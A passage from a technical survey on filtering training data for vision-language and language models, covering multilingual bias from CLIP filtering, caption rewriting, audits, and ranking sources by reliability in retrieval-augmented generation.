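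The classifier has to be weak so that it detects only broad categories that lost many images. A strong one could learn the filter's exact rule. Applying the weights brought the frequencies of "man" and "woman" to within 1% of their values in the unfiltered data.

Reweighting can't correct bias that was present before filtering, and even the unfiltered model drew more men than women as chief executives. Nor can it restore a kind of image that the filter removed completely. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that, for the next version, the company loosened its broad filters for sex and violence and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. It says these changes enlarged the dataset and reduced the bias against images of women, but gives no figures.

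### Remedies and their price

The simplest way to keep more non-English data is to keep the top 30% within each language instead of the top 30% overall. With the retention rates from DataComp, the share of English pairs kept would fall from 48% to 30%, a loss of three in every eight English pairs that the filter now keeps. The other languages would keep 50% more pairs. But this changes only how many pairs are kept in each language, not how well they are chosen. If CLIP can't match Telugu captions to images, its top 30% of Telugu pairs may be little better than a random 30%. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* suggests different levels of filtering for different subgroups in general, and notes that dividing the data into subgroups is itself difficult.

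A filter trained on English can score non-English captions more accurately after machine translation into English. *Multilingual Diversity Improves Vision-Language Representations* (2024) found that the benefit depends on refiltering the whole pool with the translated captions. Translating only the pairs that passed the original filter isn't enough, presumably because that filter has already removed the good non-English pairs.

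**Upsampling rare languages.** Wang and colleagues took seven languages that together make up 0.8% of their data, from Hindi at 0.267% to Maori at 0.001%, and raised each to 1% of the training samples. With the 100-billion set and the medium-sized model, accuracy at matching captions with pictures in these languages rose from 25.0% to 29.9%. It fell by 0.3 points in the other languages, and the average over the standard tests fell by 0.7 points.

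Upsampling only repeats existing data. The full set contains only about a million Maori pairs, so the model trained on each of them roughly a thousand times. Its accuracy at finding the right picture for a Maori caption rose from 0.4% to 3.8%. Swahili pairs were repeated only about 22 times, and the model's accuracy at finding Swahili captions rose from 20.5% to 34.2%.

A larger model doesn't make up for the missing data either. *Language-Conditioned Visual Grounding with CLIP Multilingual* (2026) compared which part of a picture a model selects when given the same prompt in English and in another language. With an image encoder seven times as large, the selections matched more closely for Arabic and Chinese but less closely for Basque and Luxembourgish.

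**Balancing by concept.** OpenAI built the original CLIP dataset without a CLIP filter. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes how OpenAI searched for image-text pairs whose text matched one of about 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query. If "bicycle" matches 2 million pairs and "Milad Tower" matches 300, the method keeps 1% of the bicycle pairs and all 300 tower pairs. It drops a caption like "IMG_2187.jpg" because it matches no query. The method doesn't check the image, so a photograph of soup with the caption "red bicycle" can stay.

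MetaCLIP reproduced this method openly, and *Meta CLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended it to worldwide data, again without using another model as a filter. Multilingual models usually do worse in English than English-only ones, but *Meta CLIP 2* reports that its ViT-H/14 model beat its English-only counterpart by 0.8% on ImageNet, the main English benchmark.

DataComp's attempt to balance a pool of image-text pairs by object failed. But it repeated pairs with rare objects, so the result may not apply to a cap, which only removes pairs with common objects.

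WAON and DanQing use filtering built around Japanese and Chinese, respectively. Sugiura and colleagues warn that even a multilingual CLIP may misjudge pairs specific to Japanese culture. Building a filter for one language requires enough good pairs in that language to train a scorer. The filtering network that matched OpenAI's CLIP on DataComp was trained on about 12 million pairs. Maori has a million pairs of any quality in a 100-billion-pair dataset, which is too few for this approach.

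Pouget and colleagues trained models on data in all languages and then briefly on English image-text pairs. These models matched or beat English-only models on the standard tests and stayed ahead on the cultural ones. Reversing the order worked less well, because models that started with English alone never caught up on the cultural tests. Of these remedies, training on English last requires the least from a developer who already has the unfiltered data.

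### What a looser filter lets back in

A looser filter lets in more of the noise that lowers accuracy on standard tests. It also lets in more harmful material, some of which a CLIP filter removes even though CLIP scoring was never meant to detect it.

Hong and colleagues also measured this. In a sample of about 400,000 DataComp pairs, 4,104 came from sites that the internet company Cloudflare classes as pornographic, violent or extremist, and all of these had already passed DataComp's safety classifiers. The CLIP filter kept 25% of them, not much less than average, but it kept only 11 of the 211 with sexually explicit captions. Without the CLIP filter, explicit captions would therefore make up about six times as large a share of the dataset. These counts are small, and they leave out images, other languages and other sites.

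A team that loosens its quality filter needs better safety filters. Dropping every site that Cloudflare flags would remove about 1% of the pool and require no image downloads. Hong and colleagues argue that classifiers can never guarantee the removal of child sexual abuse images, and recommend also comparing images with hash lists of known material. The DALL·E 2 case shows that safety filters, like quality filters, need to be checked for side effects.

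### Auditing a filter before training

An audit compares retention rates between groups while the threshold is still easy to change:

1. **Sample the pool, with extra pairs from rare groups.** If 0.036% of pairs are in Telugu, as in Google DeepMind's data, a random sample must contain about 2.8 million pairs to include 1,000 of them.
2. **Label the sample automatically.** The language setting of the web page is more reliable than a detector run on a six-word caption. Country domains give a rough region, and keywords or site categories give the topic. OpenAI counted keywords in hundreds of millions of captions within minutes.
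3. **Calculate the retention rate $\rho$ for each group,** separately for every filter.
4. **Check some rejected pairs by hand.** Someone who knows the language and region looks at 200 rejected pairs from each group and records the share $q$ that were good.

The last step separates bias from noise. If nearly all the pairs that pass are good, then

$$\text{share of good pairs kept}\approx\frac{\rho}{\rho+(1-\rho)\,q}$$

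The figures in this example are invented:

| Group | In the sample | Kept | Retention rate | Good among rejected | Good pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English captions | 350,000 | 168,000 | 48% | 10% | 90% |
| Spanish captions | 80,000 | 20,000 | 25% | 20% | 63% |
| Hindi captions | 3,000 | 300 | 10% | 45% | 20% |
| English captions on Indian sites | 10,000 | 3,500 | 35% | 25% | 68% |
| Spare-parts catalogues | 20,000 | 2,000 | 10% | 2% | 85% |

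The filter retains Hindi captions and spare-parts catalogues at the same rate. It correctly rejects the catalogues, which consist mostly of part numbers, but it also discards four of every five good Hindi pairs. The remedy for Hindi is a different scorer, or translation before scoring, because a lower threshold would also bring back bad pairs. The row for Indian sites shows that the filter also loses good pairs with English captions, which a breakdown by language alone would hide.

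With 200 checks, the 45% for Hindi has a margin of error of about seven points, small enough to distinguish it from 2%. The audit should also cover the whole sequence of filters, because small differences between languages compound. Three filters that each keep 95% of the good English pairs and 80% of the good Hindi pairs leave 86% of the English and 51% of the Hindi.

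## Rewriting captions instead of discarding pairs

A filter that rejects a pair because its caption is "IMG_2187.jpg" also discards a usable photograph of a bicycle. Recaptioning keeps the photograph and uses a model to generate a new caption from it. This leaves more distinct pairs to train on, so a long training run repeats each of them less often. It can also save photographs whose captions are accurate but in a language the scorer doesn't support.

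### Original captions, new captions and mixtures

Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*, ran the main controlled test. They had BLIP-2 caption every image in three of DataComp's pools from the image alone, then trained CLIP models with DataComp's fixed settings. These are results for the pool of 128 million pairs, where "best 30%" means the images whose original captions have the highest CLIP scores:

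| Captions used in training | Pairs | ImageNet | Average of 38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions, best 30% | 38.4 million | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| New captions for the same images | 38.4 million | 26.1% | 34.6% |
| New captions for the whole pool | 128 million | 28.1% | 35.7% |
| Original for the best 30%, new for the rest | 128 million | 29.7% | 36.5% |
| The same mixture, without low-scoring new captions | 83.6 million | 31.7% | 36.8% |

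Replacing captions that already matched their images well lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points, though it raised the average. Bringing back images that the filter had discarded produced the larger gain. Rewritten captions still need filtering, since about half of them fell below the cut-off that the original captions had to pass, and dropping those added two points on ImageNet.

Joining the original and new captions end to end for the best 30% worked less well on ImageNet (29.9%) than keeping the original alone.

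The gain was largest in image-text matching. The average score on COCO and Flickr30K, two collections of captioned photographs, rose from 19.7% with the best 30% of original captions to 38.0% with the filtered mixture. BLIP-2 had been trained on COCO, which probably raised the COCO score.

### Why new captions lose their lead in larger pools

Each cell in the next table gives ImageNet accuracy followed by the average over 38 tests. The image filter comes from DataComp and keeps pictures similar to those in ImageNet.

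| Training data | 12.8 million | 128 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original captions, no filter | 2.5% / 13.2% | 17.6% / 25.8% | 45.9% / 43.7% |
| Original captions, best 30% | 5.1% / 17.3% | 27.3% / 32.8% | 57.8% / 52.9% |
| New captions, best 50% | 8.0% / 20.3% | 30.2% / 37.0% | 52.6% / 52.2% |
| Filtered mixture | 7.6% / 19.7% | 31.7% / 36.8% | 59.8% / 55.1% |
| Original captions and image filter | 3.9% / 14.4% | 29.7% / 32.8% | 63.1% / 53.7% |
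| Filtered mixture and image filter | 4.5% / 15.3% | 28.1% / 31.4% | 64.3% / 54.9% |

On the two smaller pools, new captions alone beat filtered original captions by 2.9 points on ImageNet, but on the largest pool they were 5.2 points behind. The mixture beat filtered originals at every scale, though its lead at 1.28 billion pairs was only 1.2 points when the image filter was added to both.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest two reasons. The first is that BLIP-2's captions are less varied than people's, and the gap widens as the pool grows. In ever larger samples, the numbers of distinct nouns and distinct three-word sequences grew more slowly for the new captions. The second is that the choice of images matters more in a large pool, and a new caption can't improve a dull image. A third reason is probably that losing images to a strict filter does less harm when the pool is large.

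A better filter can also weaken the case for rewriting captions. Fang and colleagues' fine-tuned filtering network later beat every result in the table's last column without changing any captions.

Results also depend on the captioner, and CIDEr, the usual test of captioners, is a poor predictor of how useful their captions are for training. CIDEr compares a model's captions with ones that people wrote for the same pictures. Training BLIP-2 further on COCO raised its CIDEr score from 80.6 to 119.7, but the ImageNet accuracy of a CLIP model trained on its captions fell from 28.1% to 22.7%. The captions had become less varied, with the number of distinct three-word sequences in a million captions dropping from 2.7 million to 2.0 million. Image-text matching improved, however, so which captioner is better depends on what the final model is for.

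### Captioning in recent models

*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey of image generation, describes recaptioning as the industry standard for web images. The survey includes Z-Image's captioner, which reads all the text in a picture before describing it. This makes the generator better at drawing legible words.

To build the vision-language model described in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter captioner to rewrite the captions of Chinese and English web pairs, using both the image and the original text. If the original text includes "Milad Tower", this captioner can keep the name and add what the tower looks like, whereas BLIP-2 had to guess the name from the image alone. The team also removes duplicates by comparing the new captions instead of the images. This works only if the captions are specific, because two different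 beaches captioned "a sandy beach with palm trees" would count as duplicates. The report does not show how much the new captions contribute.

*TuringViT* (2026), from the carmaker Xpeng, does measure it. The team removes blurred, tiny and oddly shaped images, then has several models write captions for each remaining image, using different prompts. After checking the captions against one another for errors, the software scores each caption $c$ for image $I$:

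$$S(I,c)=s_{\text{vl}}(I,c)+\alpha\,\mathrm{Norm}\big(s_{\text{text}}(c)\big)$$

The first term is the corrected CLIP score from earlier, which lowers the rank of captions that would fit many other images. The second measures how informative the wording is, using statistics such as entropy, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. "A bicycle" would score lower than "a red bicycle leaning against a brick wall" on both terms. Each image keeps its highest-scoring caption. Since entropy tends to rise with the number of different words, the second term probably favours long captions, including wordy ones.

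For models trained with ten passes over 25 million pairs, recaptioning raised the average over six image-recognition tests from 49.4% to 60.7% and ImageNet accuracy from 56.6% to 64.8%. After the researchers had also changed the image resolution and augmentation, removing a fifth of the pairs raised the average from 74.4% to 76.8%, even though the model trained on a fifth fewer samples. These gains of 11.3 and 2.4 points don't show whether rewriting works better than filtering, because filtering came last, when the captions were already good.

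The result is surprising because the images came from sources including LAION-2B and DataComp's best dataset, both already filtered by CLIP score. Nguyen and colleagues had found no such benefit on LAION data, where BLIP-2's captions for 41 million images scored 0.7 points lower than the originals on ImageNet and 0.2 points higher on average. Better captioners are the most likely explanation, but Xpeng's model also started from pretrained encoders, so the two experiments differ in more than the captions.

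### Rewriting web pages for language models

Developers of text-only datasets also choose between discarding and rewriting low-quality data. Su, Kong and colleagues note in *Nemotron-CC* that the filters behind the best English datasets remove 90% of the data, which is why their dataset includes rephrased text. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) says that rare facts are concentrated in the little-read pages that standard filters discard, and describes rewriting rejected pages to recover their content.

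*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026) goes further by giving a language model a page's raw HTML and a written description of useful training data. The model then either turns the page into training text or discards it, which replaces both the filters and the software that extracts text from HTML. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) reports that the choice of extractor can change a model's score by up to 10 points on questions about tables and 3 points on programming.

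From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, generative curation produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's strict filtering and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's method. Liang compared models by bits per byte:

$$\text{bits per byte}=-\frac{1}{B}\sum_t \log_2 p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $B$ is the length of the test text in bytes and $p$ is the probability the model gives each token, given the tokens before it. Lower scores are better. Models with 157 million, 1 billion and 2.9 billion parameters scored up to 12.9% lower than models trained on the other two datasets. The lead over Nemotron-CC probably comes more from better text than from more text, since the difference in quantity is small. The score measures how well a model predicts text, so a 12.9% reduction doesn't mean 12.9% more correct answers.

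Running a language model on every page of the web would take too much computation, so Liang trained three small models to imitate it: a fastText classifier and two networks with 26 million and 68 million parameters. Their decisions to keep or discard match the large model's 94.6% of the time. Surprisingly, their data was even better, lowering the best bits per byte of the two larger models by a further 5.3 to 9.1%. Models this small are better at choosing parts of a page than at writing new sentences, so much of the benefit may come from careful extraction rather than rewording. Liang used the small models to build Atlantic-CC, a dataset of 17.1 trillion tokens.

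### What rewriting costs

On one A100 processor, BLIP-2 captioned 75 images per second, while a CLIP model scored 490 pairs per second. Captioning the pool of 1.28 billion images took 4,740 processor-hours, about five times as long as training a model on that pool. If half of the new captions fail the filter, recovering one pair takes about as much computation as training on ten. A 32-billion-parameter captioner would need far more, and Xpeng's method multiplies the work by the number of captions per image.

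Synthetic captions can contain invented details. In Nguyen and colleagues' random examples, an advert for a 2003 Mercedes was recaptioned "2002 mercedes-benz c-class for sale". A photograph of a house was labelled with one street address, but BLIP-2 made up another in a different street. A CLIP score is unlikely to catch either error. Checking captions against an object detector catches some mistakes, but not a wrong year. In *Entity-Faithful Repair of Synthetic Supervision for Zero-Shot Image Captioning* (2026), removing such a check lowered a captioning model's CIDEr score from 98.5 to 79.8, though the training images were also AI-generated.

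A captioning model writes all its captions in a similar style. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports that synthetic captions improved video retrieval but lowered classification accuracy. The team suspected the cause was repetitive phrasing, which it found in about 3% of the captions, and used a small language model to reword them.

The captioner's biases also carry over to the trained model, sometimes for the better. When trained on the best 30% of original captions, Nguyen and colleagues' model correctly classified the gender of 89% of white men's faces but only 47% of white women's. When trained on BLIP-2's captions, it correctly classified 74% and 71%. For Black women, accuracy rose only from 20% to 37%.

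Rewriting a caption can remove names and facts. A portrait with the original caption "lutz" became "a man sitting on a chair with a blank background". The new caption describes the picture better, but a model can't learn the man's name from it. Images often can't supply the names, dates and places in their captions. For the photograph of the flooded street, a captioner that sees only the image would remove the wrong city, but it would also remove a correct one. A captioner that also sees the original text could copy the wrong city into a more polished sentence.

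### Keep, rewrite or discard

These results suggest deciding about the image first and the caption second:

1. **Discard the pair if the image is useless or unsafe.** One of the random examples paired a caption about a woman's shirt with a "loading" graphic. BLIP-2 described the graphic correctly, which made a well-matched pair that was still hardly worth training on. Size rules, safety checks and duplicate removal should therefore run before captioning.
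2. **Keep the original caption if it fits well.** In the 128-million-pair experiment, the best cut-off for ImageNet kept about the top 30%. With a stronger captioner the right share may be smaller, and for image search or image generation it may be better to rewrite these captions too. Captions in other languages need a scorer that understands them.
3. **Rewrite the rest if the run needs more distinct pairs.** If the well-matched pairs already last for the whole run with only a few repetitions, discarding the others is cheaper. Otherwise, give the captioner the original text, and let it use a name, date or place only if that text or writing in the picture contains it. If the website is unreliable, describe only what is visible.
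4. **Score the new caption and discard the pair if it fails.** Store the original text anyway, so that a better captioner can try again.

Anyone planning to caption the whole pool should first compare the mixture with filtering alone in a small training run. The test pool shouldn't be too small, because new captions looked best on the smallest pools.

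## Filtering sources when a model retrieves web content

A single false page does far more harm in retrieval-augmented generation than in training, where many other pages dilute its effect. If a model reads five documents before answering a question, one false document is a fifth of its evidence.

False documents can also be more common in search results than in the collection being searched, because a page written around a particular question matches that question very well. In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) assembled 120 health documents, ten of which contained deliberate falsehoods. These ten made up 8% of the collection but 32% of the top-five results across ten test questions.

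An operator can filter the index, the ranking or the fetched passages. Deleting a site from the index keeps it out of every answer and adds no delay when a user asks a question, but the operator must decide without knowing the question. For example, a village museum with a low link ranking and no credibility rating may have the only page about the village's old mill. Lowering the site's rank instead keeps it available for such questions. A passage filter evaluates each fetched passage alongside the question, so it can keep one good paragraph from a poor page, but it must run a model on every passage while the user waits.

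### A question about a photograph

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a flooded street and asks where and when someone took it. A system with all the usual filters would go through these steps:

1. **Search.** The system turns the photograph into a vector and looks for similar pictures in its index, or sends it to a reverse image search. It may also search for text that matches the question.
2. **Fetch.** It collects the matching pictures, their captions and the pages around them, and splits the text into passages.
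3. **Filter the passages.** In *ReAG* (2025), a "critic" model reads the photograph, the question and one passage at a time, then estimates the probability that the passage is useful. The system keeps passages above a threshold.
4. **Filter the pictures.** *Utility-Oriented Visual Evidence Selection for Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) asks a model whether each fetched picture would help to answer the question when seen together with the original.
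5. **Rank.** The system orders what is left by relevance and, if it has reliability scores, by source.
6. **Answer.** A vision-language model receives the photograph, the question and the best of the fetched material.

The search in step 1 can return a similar street in another city, or the same photograph with a false caption, which is harder to catch. Steps 3 and 4 test whether a result is useful for answering the question, and a fluent caption that names a city and a year looks very useful even when it is false. A CLIP score has the same weakness, because the false caption still correctly describes a flooded street.

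Reverse image search usually improves a model's answers, but it also causes mistakes that the model would not have made from the photograph alone. *Multimodal Adaptive Retrieval Augmented Generation through Internal Representation Learning* (2026) trains a classifier on the model's internal vectors to decide, for each question, whether to use the search results. This worked better than always using them on three question-answering datasets, by varying amounts.

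### What noisy results do to the answers

Retrieved images can lower a model's accuracy. *MRAG-Bench* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,353 multiple-choice questions about photographs whose subjects are hard to recognise, such as a car seen from an unusual angle. Hand-picked images raised the accuracy of all ten open models tested, but retrieved images lowered it for nine of them, by 0.9 to 8.7 points. GPT-4o gained 5.8 points from the hand-picked images and only 0.3 from the retrieved ones.

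People who took the same test gained 33.2 percentage points with hand-picked images and 22.9 with retrieved ones. They had more room to improve than GPT-4o, since they started at 38% and it started at 69%. But they kept about two thirds of their gain when the images were noisy, while GPT-4o kept almost none of its own.

Cai, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *CrossModalQA*, tested questions that need several texts and pictures together. The material came from Wikipedia and its image library, so the noise was mostly irrelevant or missing evidence, not falsehood. GPT-4o wrote all the answers in this table:

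| What GPT-4o received with the question | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.3% |
| Texts and pictures found by one retrieval system (M²RAG) | 14.2% |
| Pictures found by another (mKG-RAG) | 19.0% |
| Texts found by the same system | 19.2% |
| The correct texts | 49.8% |
| The correct pictures | 50.2% |
| The correct texts and pictures | 66.1% |

M²RAG put at least one relevant item in its top five for 71% of the questions, but on average it found only 32% of the items a question needed. On a measure that gives credit for partly right answers, it scored 27.5%, practically the same as GPT-4o alone (27.6%).

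False captions need a separate test. *Benchmarking Multimodal Knowledge Conflict for Large Multimodal Models* (Jia, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests models by showing them a real picture with a false description, then asking a multiple-choice question about the same subject. For example, a picture of the Empire State Building might be labelled "Eiffel Tower", or a picture of Elon Musk might come with the wrong year of birth. The table gives the share of answers that followed the false description.

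| What the description got wrong | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| The name of the person or thing | 15% | 41% | 11% |
| The meaning of a gesture, action or symbol | 21% | 26% | 30% |
| A fact about the person or thing | 48% | 45% | 43% |
| Average over all questions | 30% | 41% | 27% |

A model can check the name of a famous building against a picture, but not a person's year of birth. The wrong city and year for a flooded street are probably closer to the third row. Jia and colleagues found that models were good at detecting conflicts between a description and their training knowledge when asked directly. But the benchmark uses very well-known people and places, and a model's training data doesn't include a flood from last week.

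Even accurate text can do harm. Jung and Wang (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, compared answers with and without a correct document, on questions that included X-rays and aerial images. Such documents generally improve average accuracy, but they also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The explanation they propose concerns attention, the weights a model gives to the pieces of its input. The weights $A_i$ add up to 1, so the image's share is

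$$M_{\text{vis}}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image}}A_i$$

A long document is bound to reduce the share of attention on the image, so it is more telling that the remaining attention also became less focused. *When RAG Hurts* (2026) found the same pattern, with attention moving from the relevant part of the image to the background.

However, Jung and Wang found no statistical difference in attention to the image between right and wrong answers, so attention can't be the whole explanation. But two medical models were more accurate when the evidence was in the last fifth of the document than when it was earlier. A passage filter may therefore help just by shortening the text, and the system can put the strongest passage last.

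Cai and colleagues' results also suggest that extra text can distract a model. On questions whose answer was visible in a picture, GPT-4o was right 66.6% of the time when given the correct pictures and 64.2% when also given the correct texts. The added text seems the likelier cause of the drop, since GPT-4o had the correct pictures in both cases. Cai and colleagues instead attribute the difference to the correct picture showing what the question is about.

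Developers can also train a model to cope with noise. *SURf* (2024) found that irrelevant material had a large effect on two vision-language models, and it trains models to use retrieved information selectively. *RoRA-VLM* (2024) adds one random, irrelevant item to the retrieved material in each training example. This should help a model ignore irrelevant items, such as a picture of the wrong street, but it doesn't train the model to handle a relevant caption that is false.

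These tests mostly used models from 2023 to 2025, so current ones may be less easily misled.

### Multiplying similarity by a source prior

A source prior is a number that says how far to trust a kind of source before reading the document. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon multiply it by the similarity between the question $q$ and the document $d$:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s_d)$$

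Here $s_d$ is the type of source. The priors, set by hand, range from 0.95 for peer-reviewed articles and 0.90 for government pages down to 0.50 for blogs, 0.40 for users' posts and 0.30 for AI-generated text.

Suppose a blog post has a similarity of 0.80 and a government page has a similarity of 0.70. The blog post scores 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.40 and the government page scores 0.70 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the government page ranks higher. It would still rank higher with a similarity of only 0.45, even though it might not answer the question at all.

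The system reordered the 15 most similar documents for each question. Precision@5, here the share of the top five documents that were on the right topic, rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but a measure of trust isn't meant to improve topical relevance. The share of false documents in the top five fell only from 0.32 to 0.28 (from 16 of 50 places to 14). It rose on two of the ten questions, and every question still had at least one false document in its top five.

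Even this small reduction depended on the false documents being openly labeled as AI-generated or user-written. In a further test, false documents labeled as coming from trusted source types were harder to move down the ranking. The formula also does not account for copying. If ten blogs republish one false article, all ten copies get nearly the same score and can fill the top five. If a respected newspaper repeats the story, that copy gets the newspaper's prior.

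### Learning from a source's record

A system can instead learn which sources to trust from the answers they have helped to produce. Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, call their version dRAG. After each answer, the system estimates how much every document $d$ influenced it, a number $f(d)$. One way to do this is to leave out different sentences and measure how much the answer changes. It then updates the reliability $R_i$ of the source that supplied the document:

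$$R_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}R_i+f(d) & \text{if the answer was correct}\\ R_i-f(d) & \text{if the answer was wrong}\end{cases}$$

Every source starts with a reliability score of 10. If a document with an influence of 0.3 leads to a correct answer, its source's score rises to 10.3, and if the answer is wrong, the score drops to 9.7. Correctness is judged from user feedback or from questions with known answers. When the model answers without relying on the document, a separate usefulness score falls and the reliability score stays the same.

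To rank documents, dRAG takes a weighted average of relevance and the source's reliability, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=(1-\alpha)\times\text{relevance}+\alpha\times\text{reliability}$$

Lu and colleagues tested this with six simulated sources, ranging from fully clean to fully corrupted. In one setting, all six held the same documents, but each successive source had more of the right answers replaced by random words. In the other, each source held different documents. The table shows accuracy after 500 practice questions for two sizes of the language model Llama.

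| Setting | Model | No reliability scores | Learned reliability | All sources clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same documents everywhere | 3 billion parameters | 30.6% | 42.7% | 44.2% |
| Same documents everywhere | 8 billion parameters | 37.4% | 46.6% | 49.0% |
| Different documents in each source | 3 billion parameters | 28.7% | 30.6% | 44.2% |
| Different documents in each source | 8 billion parameters | 34.4% | 37.4% | 49.0% |

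Filtering sources helps more when every source has the answer, because the system only has to find the clean one. On the web, sources are much more likely to hold different documents. The most reliable source then often doesn't have the answer, and the gain from filtering shrinks to two or three points.

The update rule can also lower an accurate source's score, since a true page loses points along with a false one when both influence a wrong answer. A site that copies a good source gains as much credit as the original and can later use it to promote false pages. Coordinated feedback can raise or lower any score. Lu and colleagues store the scores on a blockchain, which makes the record hard to alter but can't show whether the feedback was honest.

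#### Using agreement instead of feedback

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate source reliability without feedback by comparing sources with one another. The system sends the same questions to all $N$ sources and gives them equal weight at first. For each question, it treats the answer with the most weighted support as correct. It then calculates each source's reliability $w_i$, the share of its answers that match those treated as correct. The source's new weight is $Nw_i-1$, and the process repeats until the weights converge.

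In one example, the question is when a television series would return. Three of the six sources had no answer. Two gave November 2018, with estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, and one gave November 2017, with 0.89. Simple voting picks 2018 by two votes to one. With the new weights, the correct answer, 2017, scores 4.34, while 2018 scores 0.56 + 0.92 = 1.48.

The method also did well on three real sources whose claims had been fact-checked, using news search results for comparison. It estimated that 17.5% of one politician's claims were true, close to the fact-checkers' figure of 16.5%. The estimate was further off for a social media account that posts breaking news, at 66% compared with the fact-checkers' 74%, probably because there were fewer other reports to compare with.

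The method can fail in its first round when sources copy one another. In a simulation with nine sources, simple voting became much less accurate once more than four were mostly false, while the learned weights lost far less accuracy. But the simulated sources made errors independently, whereas copied sources repeat the same error. If copies outnumber independent sources on most questions, the first round accepts their answers as correct, and later rounds give the accurate sources less weight.

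### Spreading trust through a graph of documents

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, score individual documents. A language model compares documents two at a time and records whether they support or contradict each other. Documents from the same source also count as supporting each other. People then mark some of the documents as reliable or unreliable, and the system looks for trust scores $\tau_i$ between 0 and 1 that make this total as small as possible:

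$$\sum_{\text{support}}w_{ij}(\tau_i-\tau_j)^2+\sum_{\text{contradict}}w_{ij}(\tau_i+\tau_j-1)^2+\lambda\sum_{\text{marked}}(\tau_i-y_i)^2$$

The first sum is small when documents that agree have similar scores. The second is small when the scores of two contradictory documents add up to 1, so they can't both be rated fully reliable. The third keeps the scores of marked documents close to their marks $y_i$, which are near 1 for reliable documents and near 0 for unreliable ones. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the system's confidence in the relation, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of feedback.

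Suppose someone marks page A as reliable, page B agrees with A, and page C contradicts it. Scores close to 1 for A and B and close to 0 for C satisfy all three sums, although nobody has marked B or C. If page D agrees with C, D's score falls too.

The tests used three text datasets, each with 300 questions and about 800 to 1,000 documents. Half of the questions came with fluent false documents. With marks on 30% of the documents, the share of true documents in the top five rose from 38–57% to 77–96%, depending on the dataset and the search method. The most useful comparison separates the parts of the system, on two of the datasets:

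| Method | True documents in the top five | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 51% | 31% |
| Feedback on marked documents only | 62% | 36% |
| Feedback spread through agreement and contradiction | 79% | 44% |
| The same, with links between documents from one source | 92% | 49% |

The result in the last row is too optimistic. These two datasets don't record where documents came from, so Li and Chen invented sources and put true and false documents in separate ones. A single mark could then reveal whether all of a source's documents were true or false. Real sites mix true and false pages, so the third row is a better guide, and it still shows a large improvement over using the marks directly.

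Feedback is essential because the graph alone can't distinguish truth from falsehood. If every score $\tau$ changes to $1-\tau$, the first two sums stay the same. So when a set of false pages support one another and contradict the true page, the formula fits equally well if the false pages are scored as true and the true page as false. Li and Chen's starting scores make this worse because documents with more support start higher, and copies support one another. When someone marks one copy, its links change the scores of all the others, lowering them if the mark is correct and raising them if it is mistaken or dishonest.

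The graph is also slow to build. Comparing every pair of documents in these small collections took 10 to 18 minutes, at roughly 500 pairs per second. At that speed, comparing every pair among a million documents would take about 30 years, so a web-scale version would have to compare only documents on the same subject.

### Copies in the model's input

Copied pages that get past the ranking can also sway the model that reads them. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 language models two conflicting tables about an invented person, place or product and asked which value was right. When each table named a source, most models tended to choose the value attributed to a government or newspaper over one attributed to an individual or social media account.

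Repetition reversed this preference. When two social media accounts each gave the same table, the models' preference shifted towards social media by 34 points on average, enough for all 13 models to favour it over the government source. The shift was 30 points when one account's table appeared twice, but only 6 points when both accounts were named above a single copy, and the models then still favoured the government source. Repeated text therefore caused most of the shift, and the number of sources had little effect.

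Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough. For one small model, extra training and a reminder to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79% in one comparison. A simpler precaution is to merge passages that make the same statement before the model reads them, and to list their sources once. Schuster and colleagues warn that finding such passages is harder on the web than in their tables, where the copies were identical.

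### From text-only tests to systems with images

The tests of source priors, learned reliability and trust graphs used only text, and most used simulated sources or deliberately written falsehoods. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), which introduces a test based on misleading political evidence, argues that artificial noise makes retrieval systems look better than they are. The source-prior test also had only ten questions, so it shows only that the method can work.

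Weighting results by source should work for images as well as text, since a site's record is relevant to both. The formulas need more care, because CLIP scores lie so close together that multiplying them by a source prior would make the ranking depend almost entirely on the source. In DataComp's pool, an image-text pair in the top tenth scored at least 0.325 with the smaller CLIP model, and a pair in the middle scored 0.247. If a blog has a prior of 0.5 and a government site has 0.9, a blog pair with a similarity of 0.325 gets 0.16, while a government pair with a similarity of 0.247 gets 0.22. Rescaling the similarities to run from 0 to 1 before multiplying would reduce this problem.

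The trust graph is harder to extend to multimodal data. Its comparison model reads only text, so it could detect that two captions name different cities, but not that both captions belong to the same photograph. A multimodal version would have to match the pictures first. Text-only tests also can't measure how often a true document distracts a model from the picture in the question. A developer would need to test the whole system on questions with images, using irrelevant pictures, false captions, and accurate but long texts as separate conditions.

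### How strict to be

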